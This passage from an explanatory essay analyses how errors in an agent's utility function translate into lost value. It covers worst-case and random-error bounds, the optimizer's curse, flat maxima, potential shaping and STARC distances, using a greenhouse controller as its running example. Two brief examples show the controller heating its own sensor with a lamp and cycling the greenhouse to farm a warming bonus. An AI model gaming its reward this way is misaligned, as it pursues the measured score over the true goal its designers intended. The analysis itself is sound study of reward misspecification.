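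The agent loses nothing in the previous example because it has no decision to make. A one-step task with two actions is enough to show that the loss can be twice the error. Proposition 3 of *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives such a task. The paper is about when an agent should trust a learned world model, which predicts the consequences of the agent's actions. The agent chooses between two actions with true rewards 2β and 0. The model predicts β for both, and the agent breaks the tie in favour of the worse action. Each prediction is off by β, but the agent loses 2β. With β = 0.01, it gets 0 when it could have had 0.02. Tětek and colleagues in effect repeat this choice at every step, with 0.98 added to all the utilities.

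Zhu and colleagues use the example to show that a general bound on the loss must count the error for the best policy as well as the error for the chosen one. For the same reason, under their rule for adopting a new plan, the agent should switch from a reference plan only if the predicted gain exceeds the possible errors for both plans combined. With a utility error of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the predicted gain would have to exceed 2.

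With a lower threshold, the agent would sometimes switch to a worse plan. Suppose the reference plan truly yields 0.5001 per step and the new plan 0.5, but the agent's utility function assigns 0.4901 to the reference plan, which is 0.01 too low, and 0.51 to the new plan, which is 0.01 too high. The predicted gain from switching is 0.0199 × 100 = 1.99, but the agent would lose 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01.

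The bound holds only for agents that maximise. Zhu and colleagues describe another decision rule for a choice among three actions with true rewards 0, 0 and a larger amount, say 1. An agent following this rule takes the second action if its model predicts any positive reward for the first, and the third action otherwise. If the model predicts 0.000001 for the first action and is right about the others, the agent gets 0 instead of 1, and it would still get 0 if the error were smaller but still positive. A maximiser with the same model would take the third action and lose nothing.

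### One choice that fixes everything afterwards

A single mistake can lose as much utility as the small mistake that the agent repeats forever in the two-action example. Elsewhere in their paper, Tětek and colleagues use an environment in which one action sets the utility of all later steps to either 1 or 0. Reducing the difference between these two utilities to 2ε gives a second worst case for utility errors.

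Suppose that the greenhouse controller chooses between two varieties of tomato at the first step, and that nothing it does later matters. The better variety gives a true utility of 1 at every step from then on, and the other gives 0.98. The agent's utility function u gives 0.99 at every step with either variety, so both choices are worth 99 under u and the agent may pick the worse one. It then gets a total discounted true utility of 98 instead of 100, a loss of 2.

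The agent receives a utility of 0.98 at every step, just like the one that repeats action 0, but the loss from each decision differs. A single wrong action loses 0.02 in the repeated case, while the choice of variety loses 2. Singh and Yee interpret their bound as a limit on the expected loss at each time step, of about twice the approximation error. The repeated mistake fits that description well, but an observer looking for many slightly wrong decisions would miss the choice of variety.

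Intermediate cases give the same total. If the controller replants every ten steps and always picks the worse variety, each choice loses about 0.19 in utility, discounted to the time of the choice, and the discounted losses again add up to 2.

If the agent tosses a fair coin whenever two actions tie, its expected loss is 1 in both cases. With the single choice the loss is either 0 or 2, whereas with the repeated choice good and bad tosses largely cancel out, and the loss has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Creating a strict preference also takes a smaller change with the single choice, because the small amount s has to be added only at the first step. With s = 0.0001 the agent loses 1.9999, compared with 1.99 in the repeated case.

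The two agents' losses also differ when measured later. At step 1,000, the agent that repeats its mistake still has a loss of 2, because it could do better from then on. The agent that chose the wrong variety has a loss of 0, because loss is measured against what is still attainable, and no policy can now earn more than 0.98 a step.

Replacing the agent's utility function with the true one after 100 steps would therefore have different effects in these examples. The agent that repeats action 0 would switch to action 1 and avoid about 0.73 of the loss of 2, measured from the start. In the greenhouse with the wrong tomatoes, the correction would come too late to reduce the loss.

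## Losses when the errors are random

Noisy measurements and small samples of ratings are unlikely to produce the pattern of errors that the worst case requires. They make some steps look too good and others too bad. These errors largely cancel out over a fixed course of action, but much less so when the agent can choose what to do.

### A fixed stream of utility

Suppose the greenhouse controller follows a fixed schedule and its sensor always returns the same reading, so that only one future is possible. At each step u is too high by ε or too low by ε, with equal probability and independently of all other steps. Each error then has mean 0 and variance ε². Discounting an error by γ multiplies its variance by γ², and the variances of independent errors add up, so the error in the value of the schedule has

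variance = ε²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = ε²/(1 − γ²)

The standard deviation of the error in the value is ε/√(1 − γ²). In the running example this is 0.01/√0.0199, or about 0.07, while the worst-case error is 1. With γ = 0.999 the worst case grows to 10, but the standard deviation only to 0.22. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) proves more generally that the variance of the discounted total of random rewards in a Markov chain is itself a discounted total, with discount factor γ². In a Markov chain, the odds of the next state depend only on the current one.

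If every history has its own independent error, random percepts further reduce the error in a policy's value, because that value averages over the possible futures. With two equally likely percepts at each step, the standard deviation of this error falls from 0.07 to 0.0099, slightly less than the error in a single step.

Errors that persist from step to step do not cancel. If a faulty rating scale overrates every step of the schedule by 0.01, or underrates every step by 0.01, the value is off by exactly 1, even though nobody could have predicted the sign.

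### One choice or many

Suppose the agent in the worst-case example must choose permanently between action 1, with a true value of 100, and action 0, with a true value of 98. Independent errors could close the gap of 2 only if every error had the most harmful sign, which has probability zero. The agent therefore picks action 1 and loses nothing.

If the gap between two plans' true values were smaller, the maximiser would be more likely to choose the worse plan, but it would lose less value by doing so. For two fixed plans that share no histories, the difference between the two value errors has a standard deviation of about 0.1. By the normal approximation, the expected loss is at most about 0.017, which occurs when the true values are about 0.075 apart.

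An agent that can choose again at every step loses utility whenever the errors at a single step make the worse action look at least as good as the better one, even if the errors cancel over a hundred steps. The agent may take the worse action when u overrates it but avoids it when u underrates it, so the errors along its path are not a representative sample of all the errors.

### The expected loss in Theorem 10

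Tětek and colleagues calculate the expected loss for this environment in their Theorem 10. They draw each utility at random from two values, u* − ε and u* + ε, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. Since action 1 already has a true utility of 1, u can underrate it but not overrate it. In the running example there are four equally likely cases at each step:

| Utility u of action 1 | Utility u of action 0 | Agent's choice | True utility lost |
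|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | Action 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | Action 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | Action 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Tie, may take action 0 | 0.02 |

The tie has probability 1/4 and costs 2ε, so an agent that takes action 0 whenever there is a tie loses ε/2 per step on average. Its expected total loss is

ε/(2(1 − γ))

This is 0.5 in the running example, a quarter of the worst-case loss of 2. An agent that tosses a coin to break ties would lose 0.25. As in the worst case, a near-tie causes almost as large a loss as a tie. If action 0 is truly worth 0.9801 instead of 0.98, the agent loses 0.4975 on average, however it breaks ties.

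The proof of Theorem 10 covers only this environment, although the theorem's wording suggests that every agent with random errors of this kind loses ε/(2(1 − γ)). The same errors cause no loss where all actions are truly equally good, and they can cause a larger loss where there are more than two actions.

The expected loss is the same whether the errors change or persist, but the risk is different. If each step has new errors, the total loss averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If each action keeps the same error at every step, the agent loses 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, so a designer who tested a single copy would most likely find no loss.

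### Separate errors for every history

The probability of 1/4 is exact if the errors depend only on the time and the action. The agent then faces the same future whichever action it takes, so only the current step matters. However, Tětek and colleagues draw a separate error for every history, so actions 0 and 1 lead to different future errors. A far-sighted agent takes these errors into account, and they nearly always break the tie.

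The two continuations have the same probability distribution before the errors are drawn. By symmetry, the continuation after action 0 looks at least as good as the other with probability at least 1/2. The agent therefore takes action 0 at least half the time when the current utilities tie. This means it takes action 0 at the first step with probability at least 1/8, for an expected loss at that step of at least ε/4. The probability may be somewhat higher, because a very attractive continuation can make the agent take action 0 even without a tie.

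There is no such guarantee for later steps. The agent has steered towards histories that look good, and these are more likely to be ones where u rates action 1 correctly, so that no tie occurs. The theory of branching random walks, which describes sums of random numbers along the paths of a tree, gives the long-run result. As γ approaches 1, the average amount by which the utilities on the agent's path appear to fall short of 1 approaches εv, where v is the largest value over all θ > 0 of

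−ln(½ + e^(−θ) + ½e^(−3θ))/θ

The maximum is about 0.226, at θ ≈ 1.96, where action 0 accounts for about 11 per cent of the steps. The true loss is then about 0.22ε per step, less than half the value in Theorem 10.

A small change to the example restores the theorem's figure for far-sighted agents. Let the true utility of action 0 be 1 − ε, or 0.99, instead of 0.98. Then u assigns either 1 or 0.98 to action 0, and either 1 or 0.99 to action 1. After every history, each action has an even chance of being assigned 1. *Search cost for a nearly optimal path in a binary tree* (Pemantle, 2009) describes a matching problem, in which every point of a branching tree independently has a 0 or 1 with equal probability. About half of the numbers on a typical path of length n are 0s, but the best path has only about log log n 0s, up to constants. For a million steps, log log n is about 2.6.

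The agent can therefore plan a future in which almost every step looks perfect. In about half of those steps, it takes action 0 and the utility under u is too high. As γ approaches 1, the true loss approaches ε/2 per step, as in Theorem 10.

For any discount factor, the loss in this modified example is at least ε/4 per step. With probability 1/2, u overrates action 0, which then looks at least as good as action 1 for the current step. The continuations are equally promising, so the agent takes action 0 at least half the time when u overrates it. This remains true after earlier choices, because a history the agent has chosen to reach is, if anything, more likely to contain overrated steps. Tětek and colleagues prove a lemma to this effect for their theorem on random errors of belief, but do not apply it to utility. In the running example, the total loss is at least 0.25, an eighth of the worst-case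 loss.

### More actions

Additional inferior actions give the errors more chances to mislead the agent. Suppose there are k of them, each with a true utility of 1 − 2ε, and the errors again depend only on the time and the action. The agent can go wrong only if u underrates the best action, which has probability 1/2, and overrates at least one of the others, which has probability 1 − 2^−k. The expected loss per step is therefore

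2ε × ½ × (1 − 2^−k) = ε(1 − 2^−k)

In the running example, the total is 0.5 with one inferior action, 0.875 with three and 0.999 with ten. As inferior actions are added, it approaches 1, which is half of the worst case. It cannot exceed 1 here because u rates the best action correctly half the time, and the agent then takes that action however many alternatives there are.

### The optimiser's curse

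Decision analysts call the tendency to choose overrated options the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that even if the estimate of every option is right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate. They called the difference disappointment. In their simplest example, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, it would average about 2.

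Their result concerns the agent's expectations, not the quality of its decision. In this illustration the agent loses nothing, because all three options are equally good. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, also stresses that the curse is too much optimism about the chosen option and does not mean the agent decides badly.

The connection between disappointment and loss comes from an identity in Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, which is about experiments where a company compares several treatments and adopts the one with the best results. Rearranged and averaged, it reads

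expected disappointment = expected loss + (average highest estimate − highest true value)

Bei and Wu (2026), in *The Optimizer's Windfall*, call the term in brackets the hindsight gain. It is never negative when every estimate is right on average, because the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. In stochastic programming, which deals with optimisation under uncertainty, the same quantity is the value of perfect information. The real payoffs vary in that setting, so someone who sees them before choosing gains, whereas utility errors change only u and produce no real gain.

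With three equal options, all of the disappointment is hindsight gain. In Theorem 10's example, it is all loss. If we lower both true utilities by 0.01, so that u can overrate action 1 as well, the highest utility under u is 1 or 0.98 with equal probability. Its average is 0.99, the true utility of the best action, so there is no hindsight gain. The expected disappointment and the expected loss are both 0.005 per step, or 0.5 in total.

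Most cases are in between. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options as the gaps between their true values grow. When neighbouring values differ by one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as they first reported, and the agent picks the best option with probability 0.73. A wrong choice here loses at least one standard deviation, so the expected loss is at least 0.27 and, by the identity, at most 0.54. When neighbouring values are three standard deviations apart, the agent picks the best option with probability 0.98 and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

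The identity also gives a general upper limit on the loss from random utility errors. Suppose every error has mean 0 and never exceeds ε. The truly best policy does not depend on the errors, so u gives it the right value on average, and the hindsight gain cannot be negative. The expected loss is then at most the expected disappointment. Since u cannot overrate any policy by more than ε/(1 − γ), we get

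expected loss ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

This is half of the worst-case bound, or 1 in the running example. The argument does not require the errors to be independent, so it also covers errors that persist or that depend on the whole history. No smaller limit would hold in general, because the loss with many inferior actions comes arbitrarily close to this one. (Lowering the true utilities by ε, so that no error is cut off at 1, does not change that loss.)

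### Overrating freedom of choice

Disappointment at later steps can also cause a loss at an earlier one. Suppose the greenhouse controller must first choose between an automatic mode, which truly yields 0.505 per step, and a manual mode with ten settings that each truly yield 0.5. The errors are ±0.01, independent for each step and setting. In manual mode, u is nearly always too high for at least one of the ten settings, so the controller expects to get about 0.51 per step by picking that setting, or almost 51 in total. It expects about 50.5 from automatic mode, with a standard deviation of 0.07 due to the errors. The controller therefore chooses manual mode and loses 0.5 in total. Even if automatic mode truly yielded 0.508 per step, the controller would almost always choose manual mode and lose 0.8.

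A similar effect occurs in Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action partly from its own estimates for later actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) cites a result by Thrun and Schwartz for m equally good actions whose errors are uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. The highest estimate is then too high by ε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is ε/3 for two actions and about 0.82ε for ten. The algorithm uses these estimates to evaluate earlier actions, so the overestimation spreads to them. If it is greater for some states than others, it can change which states look better.

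Their remedy, Double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to select an action and another to evaluate it. In tests on Atari games, this reduced the overestimates and led to much higher scores in several games. The controller could do something similar if it had two utility functions with independent errors. It would use the first to pick a setting for each step of manual mode and the second to evaluate those settings. The estimated value of manual mode would then be about 50, and that of automatic mode about 50.5, so the controller would nearly always choose correctly.

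Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand. If all options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, the correction moves every estimate towards the same value by the same proportion. This removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it does not reduce the loss. The correction can improve the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one setting is known to yield 0.50, and another has an estimate of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.01. Suppose also that settings of the second kind usually yield about 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The corrected estimate for the second setting is then 0.495, halfway between 0.48 and 0.51, so the agent should choose the first.

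## When a utility error costs little or nothing

A utility error can cause a loss only by changing what the agent does. Many errors don't change its behaviour, and others change it so little that the agent loses almost nothing. Even the most harmful error of a given size can cause little or no loss.

### Errors on histories that neither policy reaches

The uniform error ε covers all histories, including those that no sensible agent would ever bring about. The loss depends on far fewer of them. The exact equation for the loss contains only the values of the best policy π* and the agent's policy π, and each value is an average over the histories that the policy can lead to. Errors on all other histories therefore drop out. Leaving out the agent's apparent advantage, which can only reduce the loss, and counting only the harmful errors gives

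loss ≤ E_π*[d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …] + E_π[e₁ + γe₂ + γ²e₃ + …]

Here d₁ is the amount by which u underrates the history one step ahead (or 0 if it does not), e₁ is the amount by which u overrates it, and so on for later steps. E_π* averages over the futures the best policy can produce, and E_π over those the agent's policy can produce. Lobel and Parr replace both terms with the worst case, which brings back the factor of 2.

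Suppose the greenhouse controller can get a true utility of 0.8 a minute by working the vent properly, or 0.2 a minute by heating its own sensor with a lamp. Its utility function is exact except that it assigns 0.7 to every minute with the lamp. The uniform error is 0.5, so the general bound on the loss is 100, which rules out nothing. But the controller never uses the lamp, because 0.7 is less than 0.8, and so it loses nothing. If u assigned 0.81 to the lamp, the controller would use it every minute and lose 60.

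Off the best policy's path, then, only overrating can cause a loss. If u overrates nothing, the second term vanishes and the loss is at most the discounted underrating along that path. A designer who is unsure how to score the lamp could therefore assign 0 to every minute in which the controller uses it. This error may be large, but it causes no loss if the best policy never uses the lamp. If the best policy uses the lamp just once, 50 minutes from now, the loss is at most 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61.

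Errors on rare histories affect a policy's value in proportion to the probability of those histories. For discounted problems, Zhu and colleagues write the error in a policy's value as 1/(1 − γ) times the average error over the situations the policy visits, with earlier visits weighted more heavily. Suppose that a power cut has probability 0.001 in any minute, whatever the controller does, and that u is wrong by up to 0.3 in such minutes. The average error is then at most 0.0003. With γ = 0.99, each policy's value is off by at most 0.03 and the loss is at most 0.06, compared with the general bound of 60 for ε = 0.3.

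Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, call the largest error a "rather unforgiving" measure. A learner's worst error tends to shrink slowly when there are very many cases and the data cover them unevenly. According to them, the earliest bound of this kind, which Whitt proved in 1978, already showed that a model has to be accurate only in a very small part of the problem for an agent to plan well with it. They make this point in reply to sceptics who think the model must be accurate everywhere.

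It is hard to know in advance which histories u must rate accurately, because the agent's policy depends on u and may steer towards a history that u overrates. Once the agent has planned, a designer can simulate its policy and check whether u overrates the histories that come up. If u overrates none of them, the only error left to account for is the underrating of the best policy, and the bound in the running example falls from 2 to 1.

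No such check can find the remaining error, because the best policy may take actions that the agent never tries. Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the agent's model is exactly right about everything the agent encounters, so no amount of watching the agent would reveal the mistake. The agent still earns nothing, although an untried action would have earned the full reward.

### Leads that the error cannot overturn

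The long-run value of an action is the true value of taking it and then continuing as well as possible. If the best action at some history exceeds every other action in long-run value by more than 2ε/(1 − γ), the agent must take it. By taking any other action, the agent would lose more than 2ε/(1 − γ), but its loss at that history cannot exceed this amount. In the running example, a difference of more than 2 is enough, but a difference of exactly 2 allows the tie between the two varieties of tomato, worth 100 and 98.

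Few single actions lead by 2. Opening the vent a minute late might reduce utility by 0.1 in that minute and by nothing afterwards. A much smaller lead is enough for such choices, provided that the present action affects neither later options nor later utilities. The future then adds the same amount to every action's value, so the agent compares only the current step's utilities. Errors of ε in two of these utilities can offset a lead of at most 2ε, which is 0.02 here, so the agent takes any action that leads by more than that.

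This condition has to hold under u as well as under u*. Suppose that, under u*, the first action affects utility only in the first step, where the better action yields 1 and the worse one 0. If u rates every step 0.01 too high after the worse action and 0.01 too low after the better one, the errors add up to 2 in favour of the worse action. This exceeds the true difference of 1, so the agent chooses the worse action and loses the whole utility of the first step.

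Choices whose effects last a limited time fall in between. If the controller replants every ten steps, and earlier crops affect neither u nor u*, it will still choose the better crop if that crop's discounted lead over the ten steps is more than about 0.19.

Suppose the agent chooses between the same two actions at every step, and the better one has a margin of 0.1. The largest possible loss is zero for all errors ε below 0.05. At 0.05 the two actions can tie, and the largest possible loss jumps to 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.99. It stays at 10 for larger errors because the agent has no worse action to take. The general bound grows in proportion to ε, and for positive errors it equals the largest possible loss only at ε = 0.05.

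More alternatives produce more jumps. The last column of the table adds two further actions, which fall short of the best one by 0.3 and 0.6:

| Uniform error ε | General bound | Largest loss, one alternative 0.1 worse | Largest loss, alternatives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
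| 0.30 | 60 | 10 | 60 |

The true maximum loss rises in steps as ε grows. It equals the bound at ε = 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, where the error is exactly half the gap to one of the alternatives. The bound overstates the maximum loss most just before each jump. At ε = 0.049, for example, the bound is 9.8 but the true maximum is 0.

In most environments the margin varies from step to step. Suppose the gap between opening and closing the vent depends on the weather and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. With ε = 0.01, u can lead the controller to the wrong choice only when the gap is below 0.02. This happens in a tenth of all minutes, and the average gap in those minutes is 0.01. The expected loss is then at most 0.001 a minute, or 0.1 in total, compared with a bound of 2. Doubling ε doubles both the share of minutes in which the controller can choose wrongly and the average gap in those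 minutes, so the maximum expected loss grows fourfold to 0.4 while the bound only doubles.

### Accepting a plan only when its lead exceeds the error

The rule that Zhu and colleagues propose for leaving a reference plan, which they call Dual-Frontier, also allows for errors of estimation. Let S be the estimated gain from switching, B a bound on the error of the agent's world model in comparing the two plans, and ξ a bound on the error from estimating the gain with a limited number of simulated runs. The agent switches only if

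S − B − ξ > 0

If S exceeds ξ but not B + ξ, the proposal looks promising but the model might be wrong about it, so the agent keeps the reference plan and gathers evidence about the model. If S is at most ξ, the agent drops the proposal. For example, with B = 2 and ξ = 0.1, the agent would adopt a plan with an estimated gain of 2.5, investigate one with a gain of 1.5 and drop one with a gain of 0.05.

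The rule applies to each comparison separately, so an agent may rely on a model for one decision and distrust it for another. In one example, the reference action succeeds with probability 0.25, a second action succeeds slightly less often, say with probability 0.24, and a third succeeds with probability 0.75. The model predicts 0.26 for the second action. It therefore wrongly ranks the second action above the reference, but an error of that size is too small to change how the third action compares with the reference.

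A new plan also needs a smaller predicted gain over the old one if the two agree at first. Zhu and colleagues refine the error bound so that it shrinks to zero wherever the proposal leaves the agent's action unchanged. The same holds for utility errors, since errors on shared histories affect both plans equally. In the running example, a new plan that departs from the old one only after 100 steps needs a predicted gain of more than 0.73 instead of 2.

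The rule was tested in small simulated worlds where the true result of every decision could be calculated. Across 11,520 requests, it reduced the share of harmful uses of the model from 5.10 to 0.30 per cent. The evidence needed to approve a plan grew with the inverse square of its true lead, so halving the lead roughly quadrupled the evidence needed. In tests where language models called software tools, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 63 per cent of tasks on its own, 51 per cent when it always followed the world model, and 92 per cent with the rule. The models in these experiments mispredicted what would happen, not its utility. The error bounds in the tool tests came from statistical calibration, so they can occasionally fail.

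An agent that follows the rule never does worse than the reference plan, but it may miss a better one. Suppose the reference plan is truly worth 50 and u assigns it 51, while the best plan is truly worth 54 and u assigns it 53. The predicted gain of 2 does not exceed the possible error of 2, so the agent keeps the reference plan and loses 4. An ordinary maximiser would switch and lose nothing. In the running example, 4 is the most the agent can lose compared with the best plan. An ordinary maximiser never loses more than 2, but it may do worse than the reference plan.

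### Smooth errors

Margins offer no protection when the agent can choose from a continuous range, because there are always alternatives that are almost as good as the best one. The loss can still be small. Suppose that the controller sets the vent to a position a between −1/2 and 1/2 at every step, with no effect on later steps. The true utility is u* = 0.9 − a², so the best position is 0. The agent's utility is

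u = 0.9 − a² + 2ηa

The added term is largest at the two ends of the range, where it equals η or −η, so the uniform error is η. To find the agent's choice, set the slope of u to zero: −2a + 2η = 0, so a = η. The true utility there is 0.9 − η², and the loss is η² per step. With η = 0.05 the agent loses 0.0025 per step, or 0.25 in total. The general bound is 0.1 per step, or 10 in total. With the standard error of 0.01 the total loss is 0.01, compared with a bound of 2. (The model assumes a finite set of actions, but vent positions 0.01 apart give the same results.)

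The loss is so small because the true utility is nearly level around its peak, so an error that moves the agent a short distance from the peak loses little utility. How far the agent moves depends on the slope of the error, not on its size. If the true utility falls by ka²/2 at a distance a from its peak, and the slope of the error never exceeds L in either direction, the agent is at most L/k from the best position and loses at most L²/(2k) per step. In the example, k = 2 and L = 0.1, which gives 0.0025 again.

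The formula also depends on k, the curvature of the true utility, and a smooth error can cause a large loss when k is zero. Let u* = 0.9 − 0.09a, which makes −1/2 the best position, and let the agent add 0.1a. The error is as smooth as before and never exceeds 0.05, but it reverses the slope of the utility function, so the agent moves the vent to the opposite end of its range and loses 0.09 per step. If the true utility instead has a sharp peak, such as u* = 0.9 − |a|, the same error causes no loss, because utility drops so steeply on both sides of 0 that adding 0.1a does not move the agent.

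An irregular error of the same size can make the agent lose almost the full 2η per step, even with the curved utility 0.9 − a². Suppose u is 0.05 too low at every vent position except 0.31, where it is 0.05 too high. The best position then appears to have utility 0.85 and position 0.31 appears to have utility 0.8539, so the agent chooses 0.31. It loses 0.31² = 0.0961 per step, or 9.61 in total, against a bound of 10. This error changes by 0.1 between neighbouring positions 0.01 apart, so it is 100 times as steep as the smooth error. A slightly wrong weight on warmth would produce a smooth error, while a single bad entry in a table of ratings would produce a spike.

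### Flat maxima

Decision analysts call the level region around the best choice a flat maximum. Within it, fairly large departures from the best choice reduce expected utility very little. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, wrote that flat maxima appear whenever a decision depends in an important way on a continuous quantity or a set of closely spaced options. They added that decision analysts had rediscovered this "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

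Their dismay had a practical reason. Psychologists paid experimental subjects for good answers, hoping self-interest would make them report accurately what they saw. In one common scheme, a subject states the probability r that an image was shown before. The payment is 1 − (1 − r)² if the image was shown before and 1 − r² if it was not. A subject who believes the probability is q maximises the expected payment by stating r = q, but stating any other r reduces it by only (r − q)². Someone who believes 0.5 but says 0.6 reduces their expected payment from 0.75 to 0.74.

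The same thing happens when there are only two possible answers but the evidence varies continuously. Suppose a subject must say which of two objects is brighter, earning 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that the subject's probability that the first is brighter is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best rule is to answer "the first" whenever this probability is above 1/2, which earns 0.75 per trial on average. A subject who answers "the first" only when it is above 3/4 earns 0.6875, about 8 per cent less. The loss is small because the two rules give different answers in only a quarter of trials, and in those trials neither answer is much better than the other.

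A utility error can produce this mistake. Suppose the subject's utility function assigns 2/3 to the correct answer and 1/3 to the wrong one when the first object is brighter, and is otherwise exact. The subject then answers "the first" only when the probability that the first object is brighter exceeds 3/4. The uniform error is 1/3, so the usual bound allows a loss of 0.67 per trial, but the subject loses 0.0625. If the two utilities are instead 0.99 and 0.01, the threshold is about 0.505, and the total loss at γ = 0.99 is about 0.0026, compared with a bound of 2.

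Winterfeldt and Edwards warn that percentages like these can mislead. Someone who tosses a coin in the brightness task earns an average of 0.5 per trial without looking at the objects, so only 0.25 per trial depends on skill. A loss of 0.0625 is 8 per cent of the most a subject can expect to earn, but 25 per cent of the part that depends on skill. Multiplying all the payments by 10 does not help the experimenter much, because the loss from careless answers stays the same fraction of what the subject can earn.

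Economists call a loss that grows with the square of a mistake second-order. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued in 1985 that such losses can matter a great deal to everyone else. A firm that fails to adjust its price fully after a shock may lose very little profit, so it has little reason to correct the mistake. But the error in its price, and the effects on the rest of the economy, grow in direct proportion to the mistake. Similarly, with η = 0.05 the controller loses only 0.0025 per step, but the vent is 0.05 away from its best position. If the draught also cools a neighbour's greenhouse, an effect u* does not include, halving η would cut the controller's loss to a quarter but only halve the extra draught next door.

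## Other ways to measure how wrong a utility function is

The uniform error ε bounds the loss but poorly predicts the loss from a particular error, because some large errors cause no loss and some small ones make the agent do as badly as possible.

### Large errors that change nothing

Suppose the greenhouse controller's utility is half the true utility after every history. The error can then be as large as 0.5, but the controller still chooses an optimal policy, because halving the utility doesn't change the ranking of policies.

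Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is a less obvious change of this kind. It starts with any bounded function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. The agent's utility is then

u = u* + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

If the agent is in state s and passes through s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the added terms have the discounted sum

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s)

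Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same weight, so the terms cancel in pairs. After n steps the only other remainder is γⁿΦ(sₙ), which shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by −Φ(s), which the agent cannot influence because it is already in s. (Adding a constant c to every step's utility is the special case in which Φ is −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.)

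For example, let the true utility be 0.6 for every minute that ends with the greenhouse warm and 0.4 for every minute that ends with it cold. An engineer who wants to encourage warming sets Φ to 0.3 for warm and 0 for cold. With γ = 0.99, this adds 0.297 for warming the greenhouse, and subtracts 0.003 for each minute of keeping it warm and 0.3 for letting it cool. The uniform error is 0.3, which gives a bound of 60 on the loss. But if the controller warms a cold greenhouse and keeps it warm, the bonus and the discounted later penalties add up to 0, and the loss is 0.

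Suppose instead that the engineer adds a bonus of 0.3 for each warming, with no charges. The uniform error is still 0.3. The controller can collect the bonus every other minute by letting the greenhouse cool and warming it again. Under u, this cycle is worth about 65.1, compared with 60.3 for keeping the greenhouse warm. The cycle's true value is about 50, so the controller loses about 10.

Utility can also be shifted between the possible outcomes of an action without affecting any decision, as long as the action's expected utility stays the same. Suppose sun and cloud are equally likely after watering, and the true utility is 0.6 either way. If u assigns 0.8 after sun and 0.4 after cloud, it is off by 0.2 every time, but the expected utility of watering is still 0.6. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) calls this S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. It cites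 a theorem that in an environment with finitely many states, two utility functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

### A small error that reverses every preference

Let r be a score between −1/2 and 1/2 for each step, and suppose that

u* = 1/2 + εr and u = 1/2 − εr

The two functions never differ by more than ε, but they rank all policies in opposite orders, so an agent that plans perfectly for u follows the worst policy under u*. With ε = 0.01, all true utilities lie between 0.495 and 0.505. If the agent can choose any score at every step, the best policy is worth 50.5 and the agent gets 49.5.

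This loss of 1 is within the bound of 2, but that has nothing to do with the quality of u, because no policy could lose more than 1 here. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about other direct measures of the difference between two functions. Scaling down a utility function and its negative can bring them arbitrarily close together, while the preferences they represent remain opposed.

### The STARC distances

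Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances, called STARC (standardised reward comparison), that avoid both problems. Each distance takes three steps to compute.

The calculation begins by removing shaping and redistribution. It replaces each utility function with a representative, chosen so that two functions get the same representative exactly when they differ only by these changes. The replacement must also be linear, so that the representative of a sum is the sum of the representatives. One method uses any fixed policy π, such as choosing actions at random, and its value V(s) in each state:

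c(u)(s, a) = E[u(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

This is how much the agent gains or loses by taking action a now and then following π, compared with following π from the start.

The next step removes the scale by dividing the representative by a measure of its size, such as the gap between the values of the best and worst policies. If the representative is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good and the representative stays unchanged. The last step measures the distance between the two standardised functions.

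Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a version that ranges from 0 to 1. For each of the two utility functions being compared, call it u, they take the function with the smallest length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) among all those that differ from u only by shaping and redistribution, and divide it by that length. They then halve the straight-line distance between the two results.

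Consider again the repeated choice between action 1, with a true utility of 1, and action 0, with 0.98. There is only one state, so shaping can only add a constant, and the smallest representative is what remains after subtracting the mean, namely 0.01 and −0.01. Dividing by the length gives about 0.71 and −0.71. Three different utility functions for the agent then compare as follows:

| Agent's utility for actions 1 and 0 | Uniform error | STARC distance | Largest loss |
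|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.49 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.98 and 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 2 |

The uniform error is largest for the only one of these functions that is harmless.

### Worst-case regret and its two bounds

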